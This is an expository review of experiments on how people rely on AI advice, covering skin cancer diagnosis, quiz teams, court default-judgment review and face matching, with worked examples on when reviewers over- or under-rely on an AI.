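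The kind of explanation also matters. Highlighted words show what influenced the AI, not whether its answer is right. If an AI calls someone a surgeon because the biography mentions a hospital, highlighting "hospital" helps only a reader who already knows that physicians work in hospitals too. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, a study with 274 participants, reliance was no better with highlighted features, similar examples, or both than with advice that had no explanation. The examples did appear to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

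A document can be hard to check because the check is slow or because it is inconclusive. Examining a tiny printed pattern on a licence under magnification may take several minutes, but it can settle whether the card is genuine. An AI that marks the right spot could save most of that time. A signature that looks slightly different from the one on file may stay doubtful however long the reviewer compares the two. Even if the AI showed which strokes it had flagged as suspicious, the reviewer would still need other evidence, such as a call to the customer.

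## How often reviewers accept wrong advice and reject right advice, and why

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, ran an experiment with an AI that was right exactly 80 percent of the time. The 50 participants had no prior training in diagnosing skin cancer. They learned its warning signs and then looked at 15 photographs of skin marks, three of which showed melanoma. For each photograph they answered "cancer" or "benign", saw the AI's answer and gave a final answer. They never found out whether their answers were right.

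The AI was right on 12 of the 15 photographs. Participants' first answers were right 53 percent of the time and their final answers 67 percent. The advice helped, but they would have gained almost twice as much by following all of it.

### Both mistakes in one experiment

The counts that Cao and colleagues report divide the 750 decisions as follows.

| First answer and AI's verdict | Decisions | Final answers that matched the AI |
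|---|---|---|
| Both right | 311 | nearly all |
| Person wrong, AI right | 289 | about 150 (52 percent) |
| Person right, AI wrong | 86 | 46 (53 percent) |
| Both wrong | 64 | nearly all |

When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about half the time, whether it was right or wrong, so they showed almost no ability to tell good advice from bad. In every 100 decisions, they rejected about 19 right verdicts, nearly a quarter of the total, and accepted about 14 wrong ones. To match the AI's accuracy after rejecting that many right verdicts, they would have had to reject more than 90 percent of the wrong ones, but they rejected about 30 percent.

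Much of the under-reliance came from caution. Participants had learned that only about one mark in five would be cancer, but their first answer was "cancer" 59 percent of the time. Of their final mistakes, 86 percent were benign marks that they called cancer. Across all 750 decisions, they missed 34 cancers and raised 215 false alarms. If they had always followthe AI, they would have missed 50 cancers and raised 100 false alarms. The participants therefore did better than the AI if missing a cancer is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, and many people would accept that it is. But only three of the photographs showed cancer, so a different set could easily reverse the comparison.

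The experiment also tested whether showing people the AI's confidence helps them use its advice better. Some participants saw no confidence figure. Others saw the AI's own percentage, a percentage adjusted to match its real accuracy, or the adjusted figure expressed as a number of cases out of 100. Only the group shown cases out of 100 switched more often when the AI was more confident. None of the displays made a significant difference to how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which ranged from 44 to 61 percent. Each of those percentages comes from about 20 decisions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to its mistakes. It was 94 percent confident that the melanoma it missed was benign, although 86 percent of participants had recognised it as cancer on their own.

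### The pattern across 106 experiments

People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. The loss was slightly larger, 0.27, for tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as document reviewers do. The same happened in the earlier face-matching studies that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews, where people with AI advice never beat the AI alone.

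Teams of people and AI did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was more accurate than the people, but better than the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and the same AI accuracy for several tasks.

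| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |

If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they correctly settled about 60 percent of their disagreements with it over hotel reviews. Always siding with the AI would have settled 69 percent correctly. For birds, they settled about 86 percent correctly, compared with 61 percent if they had always kept their own answer. So besides trusting themselves on a task they were good at, people must have recognised many of the bird images where the AI was right and they were wrong, perhaps because some of them saw how accurate it was on each type of image.

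The average also combines studies that told participants whether their decisions were right with studies that didn't. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the pooled result and reports tentative evidence that human–AI teams did better with this feedback. Explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. The studies differ in many other ways, so feedback may not be the cause. But most of the experiments didn't provide it, even though it could help people learn when to trust an AI.

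### Following wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied advice that was nearly always wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because a language model trained mostly on text is unlikely to know them. Across five experiments, 3,132 people each received six of these questions and could decline to answer any of them.

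In the experiment with 812 people, half could ask an AI for advice. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer.

| | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17 percent | 1 percent | 21 percent | 2 percent |
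| Correct | 28 percent | 10 percent | 33 percent | 17 percent |
| Confidence, out of 100 | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

When no money was at stake, access to the AI made people much less accurate and more than doubled their confidence. With money at stake, people asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 and were right more often, but they still did worse than people without the AI. Participants could avoid any loss by declining every question, but if the accuracy figures cover all six questions, the average participant lost about 8 cents without the AI and 38 cents with it.

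In a follow-up, 843 people got a reminder of the payments before each question. With these reminders, the payments raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2 to 8 percent among people with AI access, and from 32 to 41 percent among people without it. In another experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does for most document reviewers. With no money at stake, people who saw the advice answered "I don't know" 1 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people who saw no advice.

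Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no reliable way of knowing that. They stood to win or lose ten cents, so answering was worthwhile whenever their chance of being right was above 50 percent, and people with the AI were 74 percent confident on average. Given that confidence, they were right to answer. Their mistake was overestimating the AI's accuracy on these questions, and perhaps failing to notice that the questions were unusual.

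The effect on "I don't know" answers could matter in offices where reviewers can refer doubtful documents to a specialist. If advice makes reviewers feel sure enough to decide for themselves, they will refer fewer documents, and the AI's advice will be wrong on some of those they no longer refer.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Most participants in the first experiment could consult a chatbot, which gave either the right answer or that tempting wrong one at random. This made it possible to compare how people treat right and wrong advice, which an experiment with almost always wrong advice can't do. Those who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

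People with access to the chatbot could tell its right answers from its wrong ones only to some extent. If people treated an AI that was right 80 percent of the time the same way, they would be right at most 78 percent of the time. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 percent on average compared with 65 percent for people without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

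These rates cover only the questions on which participants chose to consult the chatbot, a little over half of the total, so they probably reflect the hardest questions and the people who most needed help. Participants who trusted AI more consulted it more and followed more of its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. A document reviewer who sees a recommendation on every case, including easy ones, might well reject more of the wrong recommendations.

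In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92 percent against 88), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, they would be right about 81 percent of the time, allowing for those who rejected a wrong answer but then gave another wrong one. The experiment can't separate the effect of the pay from that of the feedback.

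### Agreement that proves nothing

Reviewers may also accept wrong advice because something on the screen seems to confirm it. Mishra and colleagues tested this by asking 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. The AI, which was right 75 percent of the time, produced one assessment from the photographs, another from the car's specifications, and an overall verdict from both. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the verdict was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed.

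| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree, hidden | 70.8 percent | 37.5 percent |
| Assessments agree, shown | 80.0 percent | 25.0 percent |
| Assessments disagree, hidden | 68.8 percent | 46.2 percent |
| Assessments disagree, shown | 69.4 percent | 46.7 percent |

Seeing the two assessments agree raised people's acceptance of right verdicts by about nine percentage points and of wrong verdicts by 12.5, so they got no better at telling right from wrong. Seeing the assessments disagree had almost no effect.

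Treating agreement as a good sign is generally reasonable, because two independent assessments that reach the same conclusion are stronger evidence than one. But both assessments here came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice, and the researchers had deliberately made agreement uninformative. The same problem could arise at a bank whose software shows separate ticks for the photograph and the printed text on a licence. Staff might take the ticks as two confirmations even if both depend on one blurred scan.

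The participants rejected 30.5 percent of all verdicts, and about two-thirds of those were right. Their accuracy ranged from 62 percent when they saw only the overall verdict to 67 percent when they saw the separate assessments and written explanations. If they had accepted every verdict, their accuracy would have been 75 percent.

### Overrating one's own judgement

People could reject right advice because they underestimate the AI's accuracy or overestimate their own. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tries to separate these two causes. The August 2026 version describes an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true or false. Participants saw the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, along with a link to a web search. They entered their own estimate and then learned the answer.

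When the AI was confident, participants would have been more accurate if they had simply followed it. They gave its estimates too little weight relative to their own information. The researchers compared people's probabilities with and without the AI to estimate how much they relied on each source. By this estimate, people responded to the AI about as strongly as they should have, but too strongly to their own information. In an earlier study, Agarwal and others instead attributed the underuse of AI advice to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may depend on the task or the people.

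The reviewer described earlier, who is right 70 percent of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, should side with an 80 percent AI when the two disagree. Overconfidence can lead them to reject right advice instead. Suppose valid and forged licences are equally common, and the AI, which is equally accurate on both, says "valid". That makes the odds 4 to 1 that the licence is valid, and the reviewer's opinion that it is forged multiplies them by 3/7:

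4 × 3/7 = 12/7, or a 63 percent chance that the licence is valid

If the reviewer believes they are right 85 percent of the time, they will multiply the odds by 3/17 instead, put the chance that the AI is right at 41 percent, and reject the licence. Anyone who wrongly believes they are right more than 80 percent of the time will make the same mistake whenever they disagree with this AI.

Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts, although this had only a small effect on the quality of their own information. Making less effort doesn't necessarily mean accepting more advice, because someone can glance at a document, form a weak impression and still trust that impression over the AI.

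Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at least 7.7 percent of participants' wrong classifications came from poorly combining the AI's estimates with their own. To get this figure, they compared participants' accuracy with that of the best possible rule for combining the two. Many of the other mistakes probably happened because neither the AI nor the participant had the right information.

In this experiment, the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave the uncertain statements to people. Showing people the AI's estimates for those statements barely helped. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, the researchers estimate that even the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

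### A team that beat its advisers

The quiz competition in *AI, Take the Wheel* had much better results. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players agreed on a first answer, saw answers from two AIs and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 43 percent of the time. The AIs were right 59 percent of the time on average, and at least one of the two was right 78 percent of the time. The teams' final answers were right 82 percent of the time, which is better than they would have done by always choosing the better of the two AI answers.

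The teams rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and they failed to adopt a right answer from an AI in only 3.9 percent of the cases where their own first answer was wrong. Their task was easier than most document review because the players knew the subject, discussed each answer together and could often recognise a right answer once they saw it. The organisers had also commissioned questions meant to draw on different strengths in people and AIs. The teams improved with practice too. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which they picked the right one rose from 27 to 75 percent over the competition.

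Strong teams tended to reject too much right advice, weak teams tended to accept too much wrong advice, and teams in the middle had the best balance. There were only nine teams, so this is weak evidence, but like the fact-checking result, it suggests that people with good reason to trust their own knowledge can still trust it too much.

### How the same reviewer makes both mistakes

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe several biases with one equation, which extends the calculation for the licence. A reviewer combines what they believed beforehand, what they see in the document and what the AI says:

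final odds = (odds from the document)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (odds beforehand)^γ

For an ideal reviewer, all three exponents are 1. Anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer one sees, puts β above 1, so the reviewer gives the AI too much weight. Confirmation bias, or favouring what one already believes, puts γ above 1. The overconfidence that Agarwal and colleagues found corresponds to an α above 1.

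For example, suppose the AI says "valid" but the reviewer finds a misplaced security mark, a sign of forgery that is right 90 percent of the time. The odds that the licence is valid should be 4 × 1/9, which gives a probability of 31 percent. If β is 2, the reviewer treats the AI's odds as 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, puts the probability at 64 percent and accepts a licence they should have rejected.

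A single bias can lead the same reviewer to both reject right advice and accept wrong advice, so these mistakes don't necessarily come from separate groups who under-rely and over-rely on the AI. Reviewers who put too much weight on their own impression will reject right advice that contradicts it. They will also accept wrong advice that agrees with it, because they feel too sure to look again.

In the skin cancer experiment, participants changed their minds in only six of the 375 cases where the AI agreed with their first answer. When they kept that answer, their confidence rose by an average of 14 points out of 100. More than half of the wrong AI verdicts they accepted matched their own first answers. A reviewer who looks for mistakes only when they disagree with the AI will miss all the errors they share with it.

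When people have more than one adviser, agreement with one can also lead them to reject right advice from another. When one AI repeated a quiz team's wrong first answer and a second AI gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5 percent of cases, compared with 3.9 percent overall.

Difficulty tends to push people towards accepting advice when they know they are struggling. Quiz teams that had no first answer or weren't confident in it adopted an AI's answer 96 percent of the time, and that answer was right in 73 percent of those cases. Adopting it was usually sensible, since the teams had little else to go on, but it also meant accepting many wrong answers. When people don't realise that a case is difficult, the difficulty pushes them towards rejecting advice. In the skin cancer experiment, more than half of the participants were wrong on each of six of the 15 photographs,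 and the AI was right on five of those six.

Time pressure could also make people rely on the AI, because moving away from an anchor takes effort. Rastogi and colleagues found that people anchored less on the AI's prediction when they had longer to decide. In a second experiment, they gave people more time on cases where the AI was less confident. This helped people reject the AI's wrong predictions on those cases, but overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time.

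Shaw and Nave's results under time pressure are less clear. People followed 72 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers when they had 30 seconds per puzzle, and 75 percent when they had no limit. But with the time limit, they were much less likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one. A rushed reviewer may therefore still notice that something is wrong but not have time to work out what it is.

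Shaw and Nave cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it err, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. In the quiz competition, teams could stop an AI from answering some questions on its own for the rest of a game. One AI interrupted a question after a few words about a large-headed man in a top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to silence the AI.

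Losing some trust after a mistake is reasonable, particularly early on. Under Trattner's formula, a reviewer who treats a stated accuracy of 80 percent as equal to ten observations will lower their estimate to 73 percent (8 ÷ 11) if the first recommendation is wrong. If that reviewer is right 75 percent of the time without the system, they then have reason to ignore it, even though its accuracy is still 80 percent. The same mistake after 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, would lower the estimate only to about 79 percent.

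Compared with the best possible timing in hindsight, the quiz teams silenced an AI too late in 73 percent of cases and too early in 18 percent. When they were early, though, it was by an average of almost ten questions in a 20-question game. Ignoring an AI too soon is also harder to correct, because a reviewer who has stopped paying attention to its recommendations won't notice how many are right.

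## Results from court filings and identity documents

Two groups of experiments closely resemble everyday document review. In one, reviewers check court filings and can look up every fact in the case file. In the other, they compare a face with a photograph, as a bank clerk or border guard does, and have no text to consult.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the creditor without a trial. Defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so court staff are often the only people who check the creditor's paperwork. They receive as many as 30,000 requests a year, and the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues,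 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The audit found a defect that should have prevented judgment in 4 percent of cases, an inconsistency that called for a smaller sum in 10 percent, and an error that the creditor should have corrected first in 32 percent.

They then built an assistant to help with these reviews. A case file averages about 55 pages, some of them scanned images, and has to meet seven legal requirements. For example, it must contain evidence of the debtor's last payment, and the creditor must have sued within four years of that date. For each requirement, the software finds the most relevant pages, and a language model (GPT-4.1) copies out the relevant passages. The software discards any passage it can't locate in the original file, so the quotations are always real, although the model can still misread them. The model uses the remaining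 passages to write a verdict of "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and a short explanation. A reviewer can open the page behind each quotation and see the passage highlighted.

The researchers tested the AI assistant with 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training that a court attorney helped design. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case, and only some of the students saw the AI assistant's output. Research assistants determined the correct answers, with three independently assessing each case.

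Students with the assistant were right on about 94 percent of requirements, compared with 88 percent for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also took 25.9 percent less time, about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78 percent | 87 percent | 88 percent | 34 percent |
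| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86 percent | 94 percent | 95 percent | 30 percent |
| Debtor's last known address | 85 percent | 89 percent | 92 percent | 31 percent |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88 percent | 92 percent | 93 percent | 18 percent |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95 percent | 96 percent | 98 percent | 7 percent |
| Sworn declaration | 97 percent | 98 percent | 99 percent | 30 percent |
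| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 90 percent | 93 percent | 91 percent | 24 percent |

Students with the assistant were more accurate than unaided students by a statistically significant margin on the first three requirements. They also did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but by only one to three points, which could be chance, so the results are consistent with complementarity but don't establish it.

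This assistant was right on 87 to 98 percent of decisions, depending on the requirement, which is considerably better than 80 percent. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of its mistakes. If "most" means between half and three-quarters, the students must have accepted 95 to 97 percent of its correct decisions. At the same rates, students with an 80 percent assistant would be right 88 to 91 percent of the time, which is well above the assistant's accuracy but little or no better than students working alone.

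### Slow to find, quick to confirm

The assistant saved the most time when a student would otherwise have searched many pages for one fact. To find the date of the last payment, for example, a student without help may have to read through the complaint, the declarations and the account statements, while a student given a quotation opens one page and reads one line. In the earlier checking formula, this reduces the time each check takes.

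The two smallest time savings, neither statistically significant, also fit this explanation. Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt tends to be in a predictable place, so students spend little time searching for it. To confirm who has owned the debt, students must work out whether a series of sales connects the original lender to the company that is suing, and they still have to do this when given a quotation.

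The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every student with the assistant received verdicts, explanations and quotations together. The two largest accuracy gains were on the requirements where the assistant was furthest ahead of unaided students, so students could have improved just by following its advice. An experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues cite, gives the explanation some separate support. AI highlighting of legal complaints reduced the time students took by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries saved no time.

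Quotations are also better at showing that something is in a file than that it is missing. If the assistant reports that no document supports the debtor's address, it has no passage to highlight, so the student must search the file or accept the assistant's conclusion without checking it.

### Defects caught and valid paperwork rejected

Accuracy alone gives an incomplete picture of these results because defects were rare. Each group's 204 case reviews involved 1,428 decisions about requirements, and 89 of those requirements were defective. The percentages that Worledge and colleagues report imply the following counts.

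| | Students alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Valid requirements wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | 145 | 77 |
| Total mistakes | 167 | 91 |

Of the 76 mistakes the assistant helped avoid, 68 were rejections of valid paperwork and eight were missed defects. A student who marked everything "satisfied" would have made 89 mistakes, slightly fewer than the students with the assistant made, but would have caught no defects.

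The court, by contrast, seems to reject too few requests. In a sample of 92, it rejected none on these requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The students were much readier to reject, perhaps because they had a checklist and more time. The assistant's main benefit in the experiment was therefore to reduce wrongful rejections, which the court rarely seems to make. Students with the assistant caught nine of 11 defects serious enough to block a judgment, and students without it caught eight. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which should give a better idea of how much the assistant helps experienced staff.

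Students caught 12 of 19 address defects (63 percent) with the assistant and 13 (68 percent) without it, which is little evidence of harm. The change was larger for requests that didn't match the original complaint. Students caught 17 of 18 of these defects with the assistant and 11 without it, but they also wrongly rejected 18 valid requests instead of 13, so their accuracy hardly changed. Worledge and colleagues warn that several of the changes in detection depend on only one or two cases.

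Some over-reliance remained. The researchers counted cases where a student accepted a wrong verdict from the assistant and a student working without the assistant made the same decision correctly. They found a few such cases for most requirements, but the gains from following correct verdicts outweighed them. Because the researchers compared different students, some of those who accepted a wrong verdict would probably have made the same mistake alone.

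The correct answers are also less certain than in many experiments. When two research assistants assessed the last payment date and time limit, they agreed in 88 percent of cases. The AI assistant matched the majority view in 87 percent, so some of its apparent mistakes may be cases where careful people disagree.

### Comparing faces with a simulated aid

Matching an unfamiliar face to a photograph is harder than most people expect, and doing it for a living doesn't necessarily help. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) cites a study in which passport officers were no more accurate on average than untrained people. Individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57 to 95 percent.

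In the researchers' own five experiments, members of the public judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, as half the pairs did. They judged 84 pairs alone, then another 84 with an aid that displayed "same" or "different". The aid's answers came from a real face-recognition system, but it had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers reversed some of its answers to create mistakes. Participants knew the aid's exact accuracy in all but one experiment.

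| Aid | People alone | People with aid |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6 percent accurate | 75.5 percent | 83.5 percent |
| 97.6 percent accurate, with similarity scores | 76.2 percent | 86.6 percent |
| 92.9 percent accurate | 76.6 percent | 84.0 percent |
| 92.9 percent accurate, figure withheld | 74.3 percent | 81.2 percent |
| 90.5 percent accurate, wrong on easy pairs | 75.3 percent | 82.9 percent |
| 90.5 percent accurate, wrong on hard pairs | 76.5 percent | 83.1 percent |
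| 54.8 percent accurate | 73.9 percent | 73.6 percent |
| 54.8 percent accurate, figure withheld | 76.0 percent | 75.0 percent |

All the accurate aids improved people's results, but people using them still scored 7 to 14 percentage points lower than the aids alone. In the first experiment, the aid made two mistakes in 84 pairs. The average participant made about 14, so they must have rejected at least 12 of the aid's correct verdicts.

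The most direct test of whether people can catch a machine's obvious mistakes used an aid that was wrong on easy pairs, each of which at least 89 percent of people had judged correctly without help. People judged these pairs less accurately when the aid showed the wrong verdict, and they did no better overall than people whose aid failed on hard pairs. Carragher and Hancock had expected participants to correct the aid on the easy pairs, follow it on the rest and end up more accurate than the aid.

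Participants didn't follow the aids blindly, though. The aid that was right 54.8 percent of the time had no significant effect on their accuracy, even when they didn't know how inaccurate it was. They may have noticed it making mistakes on pairs they found easy.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports a follow-up in which 160 people used an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2 to 91.3 percent. Before using the aid, participants knew how accurate it was but predicted that they would be right only 81.5 percent of the time with its help. Only 12 expected to be more accurate than the aid. Many people apparently intended to overrule it even though they expected to be less accurate as a result.

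The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the aid improved more than the 30 who didn't. But on the two pairs that the aid got wrong for each participant, those who trusted it averaged 1.06 correct answers, compared with 1.33 for the others. So trust seems to have made people more willing to accept advice in general, without helping them tell which advice was right.

Fifteen people scored 100 percent with the aid, which suggests that some reviewers can catch the AI's errors without overruling its correct recommendations. However, each score covers only 40 pairs of faces. Three other people scored 100 percent without the aid, then made one, two and three mistakes with it on a different set of pairs. Carragher and colleagues suggest choosing staff who are good at matching faces and trust the aid, but this would need testing on far more cases per person.

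### When mismatches are rare

In most of these experiments, half the pairs show different people, while very few travellers carry someone else's passport. People can become worse at spotting mismatches when mismatches are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when 10 percent were.

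For their own experiments, the researchers assembled 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 were mismatches. A real face-recognition system classified every pair correctly, and the researchers left its results unchanged. They told participants that about 10 percent of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been right more than 99.9 percent of the time in earlier tests. Participants judged each pair first without the system's output and then with it. Following the system every time would have given a perfect score, but none of the 110 participants got one.

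One group saw only the AI's verdict, "match" or "mismatch". The other saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 meant a match. The groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but people who saw only verdicts were more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more mismatches. People who saw scores also changed their answers less when the score was close to 0.5, which is a sensible use of the extra information.

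Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing a verdict without a score can bias reviewers towards "match", and they recommend always showing the score. Their third experiment casts some doubt on the claim about bias. Another 111 people judged the same pairs with no computer output, and they were not significantly less inclined to answer "match" than the people who saw verdicts. The bias may therefore have come from seeing so many matches, not from the verdicts, and the scores may have reduced it. The researchers also recruited the groups for separate experiments, so the comparison is weaker than one with random assignment.

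In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje and colleagues varied the share of mismatches within one experiment. Seventy-eight people judged three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50, 10 or 5 percent were mismatches, with an AI that was wrong on three pairs per block. People became more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare, but their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. This is weak evidence that rarity does no harm, because the 10 and 5 percent blocks contained only four and two mismatches, and each block used different faces.

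More people beat the AI when mismatches were rarer, with 13 doing so in the balanced block, 26 when 10 percent of pairs were mismatches and 29 when 5 percent were. A person could beat the AI in the 5 percent block without catching any impostors, because someone who answered "match" every time would have been right on 38 of 40 pairs, one more than the AI.

### Stated accuracy and similarity scores

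In another of the three experiments, Kokje and colleagues told 94 students that they would use three AIs, one 95 percent accurate, one 70 percent accurate and one of unknown accuracy. In fact, the same AI gave every verdict and was right about 93 percent of the time. Students judged one block of pairs with each supposed AI and one block with no help.

Participants were significantly more accurate with the "95 percent" and "unknown" AIs than with no help. With the "70 percent" AI, the improvement fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). But participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three AIs, so the experiment doesn't show that the stated figure affected it. Participants seemed to accept more wrong verdicts from the "95 percent" AI and reject more right ones from the "70 percent" AI, but these differences could be due to chance. Only 14 of the 192 pairs came with a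 wrong verdict.

Seeing the AI's verdicts also didn't make students much more likely to beat its accuracy. Thirty students were more accurate than the AI on the block they judged without help. With AI verdicts, the number was 30 for the "95 percent" AI, 31 for the "70 percent" AI and 40 for the "unknown" one. On average, students with AI verdicts still did no better than the AI alone.

The remaining experiment tested showing a similarity percentage alongside the AI's verdict. The 75 participants were about one percentage point more accurate with it, and the improvement came entirely from pairs the AI got right. The percentages made them more certain of their answers but didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes.

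Most of the AI's mistakes were on pairs with percentages close to its cut-off between "match" and "mismatch", so a careful reviewer could have used the percentages to decide which pairs to check more closely. Participants in Mueller and colleagues' experiment did respond to scores near the cut-off, but they saw the score without a verdict. Kokje and colleagues suggest that a verdict next to the score makes people treat the score as confirmation of the verdict. Carragher and Hancock also showed both, and found no significant benefit over the verdict alone.

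### Morphed passport photographs

A forger can blend photographs of two people into one face that resembles both, a technique called morphing. If an official accepts the picture for a passport, both people may be able to use the passport to travel. A morph is harder to detect than a borrowed passport because the traveller resembles the photograph.

In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) tested 469 people from more than 40 countries who check identities as part of their work, and 103 people who don't. Each participant saw a trusted photograph from an automatic border gate next to a second photograph, and judged whether the second was genuine or morphed. The researchers had retouched the morphs to remove visible flaws such as double outlines around the iris. The participants were less accurate than the four detection programs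 in the study.

EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), which appears to summarise the same study, gives average accuracies of 64.7 percent for border guards and 72.6 percent for specialists in face comparison. Guessing would give 50 percent. People did worse when they saw only the suspect photograph, as an official does when someone uploads a picture with a passport application. The most senior document examiners scored about eight points higher than the most junior ones.

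These people worked without AI advice, so the study can't show how they would use it. But it does show that a border guard might have little basis for overruling an AI. If an AI is right 80 percent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the guard's, it will be right in 69 percent of the cases where the average guard disagrees with it. To have good reason to overrule it, the guard would need further evidence, such as an irregularity in the passport itself or the traveller's answers to questions.

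### Why the team did better with court filings

The table compares the court study with the face-matching experiments by Carragher and his co-authors, leaving out the 54.8 percent aid.

| | Default judgments | Face matching |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 88 percent | 74 to 82 percent |
| AI alone | 93 percent | 91 to 98 percent |
| People with AI | 94 percent | 81 to 91 percent |
| Defects or mismatches | 6 percent of requirements | 50 percent of pairs |
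| What people could check | Quotations and the whole case file | Two photographs |
| People with AI, compared with AI alone | 1 point better, possibly by chance | 4 to 14 points worse |

Some of these findings are well established. AI advice made law students faster and more accurate, and accurate aids made people better at matching faces. In experiments with two different sets of faces, people with accurate aids still did worse on average than the aids would have done alone.

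It is less certain why the court results were better, but it may be because the students could check the verdicts. They could look up a doubtful payment date on the page, whereas a person who doubts a face match can only look at the same two faces again. This fits the CSIRO study, in which people who could consult the source article did better than they would have by accepting every answer. But no experiment across these two settings has varied how easy it is to check an answer while keeping the task the same.

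The law students also started closer to their AI's accuracy, about four points behind it compared with 13 to 22 points in the face-matching experiments, so they had more to contribute. Vaccaro and colleagues' review found that this kind of gap matters in general. The gap may not be the whole explanation, since nearly a third of Kokje and colleagues' students, working unaided, were more accurate than the AI, and the group with AI verdicts still didn't beat it on average. Training could also have contributed, because the law students had 80 minutes of it and most of the face-matching participants had only written instructions.

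The difference in base rates is a weaker explanation. Mismatches made up as few as 10 percent of cases in Mueller and colleagues' experiments, and people still did worse than the system alone.

A bank clerk checking a driving licence does both kinds of task, so good results on the printed details could hide poor results on the photograph.

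## Warnings, confidence displays and other attempts to improve reliance

An organisation whose reviewers accept too many wrong recommendations can warn them that the AI makes mistakes, show them how confident it is, ask for their own verdict before showing the AI's, or withhold recommendations in which the AI has low confidence. Many such measures have reduced over-reliance in at least one experiment. But reviewers who reject more recommendations, both right and wrong, will also accept fewer wrong ones, so a fall in over-reliance doesn't show that a measure has worked.

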